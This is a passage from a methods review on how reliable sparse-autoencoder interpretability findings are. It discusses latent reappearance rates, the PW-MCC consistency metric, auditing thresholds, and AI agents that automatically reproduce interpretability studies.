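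A low reappearance rate should therefore reduce confidence in the dictionary as a way of finding the feature, but it should not count as proof that the model lacks the feature. The researcher can collect text that contains the rare property and test for the feature with a probe or a patch. Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe training methods that sample rare concepts more heavily. Lim and colleagues' statistics exclude any latent that fires on less than about 0.008% of tokens, because they require at least 100 activations in 1.31 million tokens.

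### Existing proposals and automated reproduction

The most direct precedent for step 2 is a 2025 position paper by Song, Muhamed and colleagues, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. It proposes that researchers routinely report the average similarity between two dictionaries after matching their $n$ latents one to one:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac1n \max_M \sum_{(i,j)\in M} \left|\cos(d_i, d'_j)\right|$$

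where $M$ is a one-to-one matching, and $d_i$ and $d'_j$ are decoder directions from the two dictionaries. TopK SAEs reached about 0.80 on language-model activations, which Song and colleagues take as evidence that consistent dictionaries are achievable.

This score is easy to compare across studies, but like an average reappearance rate, it can hide large differences between latents. Evidence for a claim about one latent must therefore include that latent's own reappearance rate.

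Song and colleagues also found that TopK SAEs recovered known features much better than standard ReLU SAEs (0.97 against 0.63), but Gerasimov and colleagues found L1 dictionaries the most stable on GPT-2. Song's synthetic test may favour TopK, because it had only 16 features, at most three were active at a time, and the TopK SAE used the correct number.

Mahale proposes a decision rule for companies that the EU AI Act requires to document how an AI system works. Evidence is acceptable only if the most common conclusion accounts for a large enough share of all reasonable analyses. Even the loosest version requires 80%, and the most common conclusion about the IOI circuit reached 41.1%. The rule is a good test of whether two auditors would agree, but they could both be wrong, since an artifact shared by all the analyses could produce 100% agreement.

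*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) favours minimal guidelines that researchers revise over time on a shared reviewing platform. It describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because of their methods. The paper also warns that a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. This warning applies to the decision table above, whose thresholds will differ between models and tasks.

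Automation could make rechecking much less work. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that reruns the code behind interpretability studies, and tested it on 30 research outputs. More than 90% failed at least one reproducibility check. The agent caught 67 of the 87 problems human experts had found, and 51 they had missed. When it could not run the code, its agreement with the experts fell from over 80% to about 45%.

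The 90% figure does not mean that 90% of the findings were false. Twenty of the 30 outputs came from AI agents, many failures were programming errors such as missing packages, and a single failed check in any of three runs counted as a failure. Rerunning code also cannot reveal an artifact that the code reproduces every time.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Mechanist*, with a system that designs its own experiments. They gave it the main claims of 16 interpretability papers but no access to the papers or their code. Human experts rated its reproductions at 83 to 92% on four aspects of quality, roughly 9 to 13% higher than Claude Code's, a general-purpose coding agent. These scores measure how well the system carried out the experiments, not how many of the original findings held up.

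Mechanist also includes an agent that checks whether a conclusion holds when the method, dataset or model changes, which covers much of steps 2 and 4. If the conclusion fails, the system revises the hypothesis or the experiment and tries again until the result is robust or the budget runs out. This repeated testing conflicts with step 7. If each revision of a false claim had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten revisions passed would be about 40%. An automated study should therefore end with one test on prompts, and ideally on a dictionary, that the system did not use while revising the claim.
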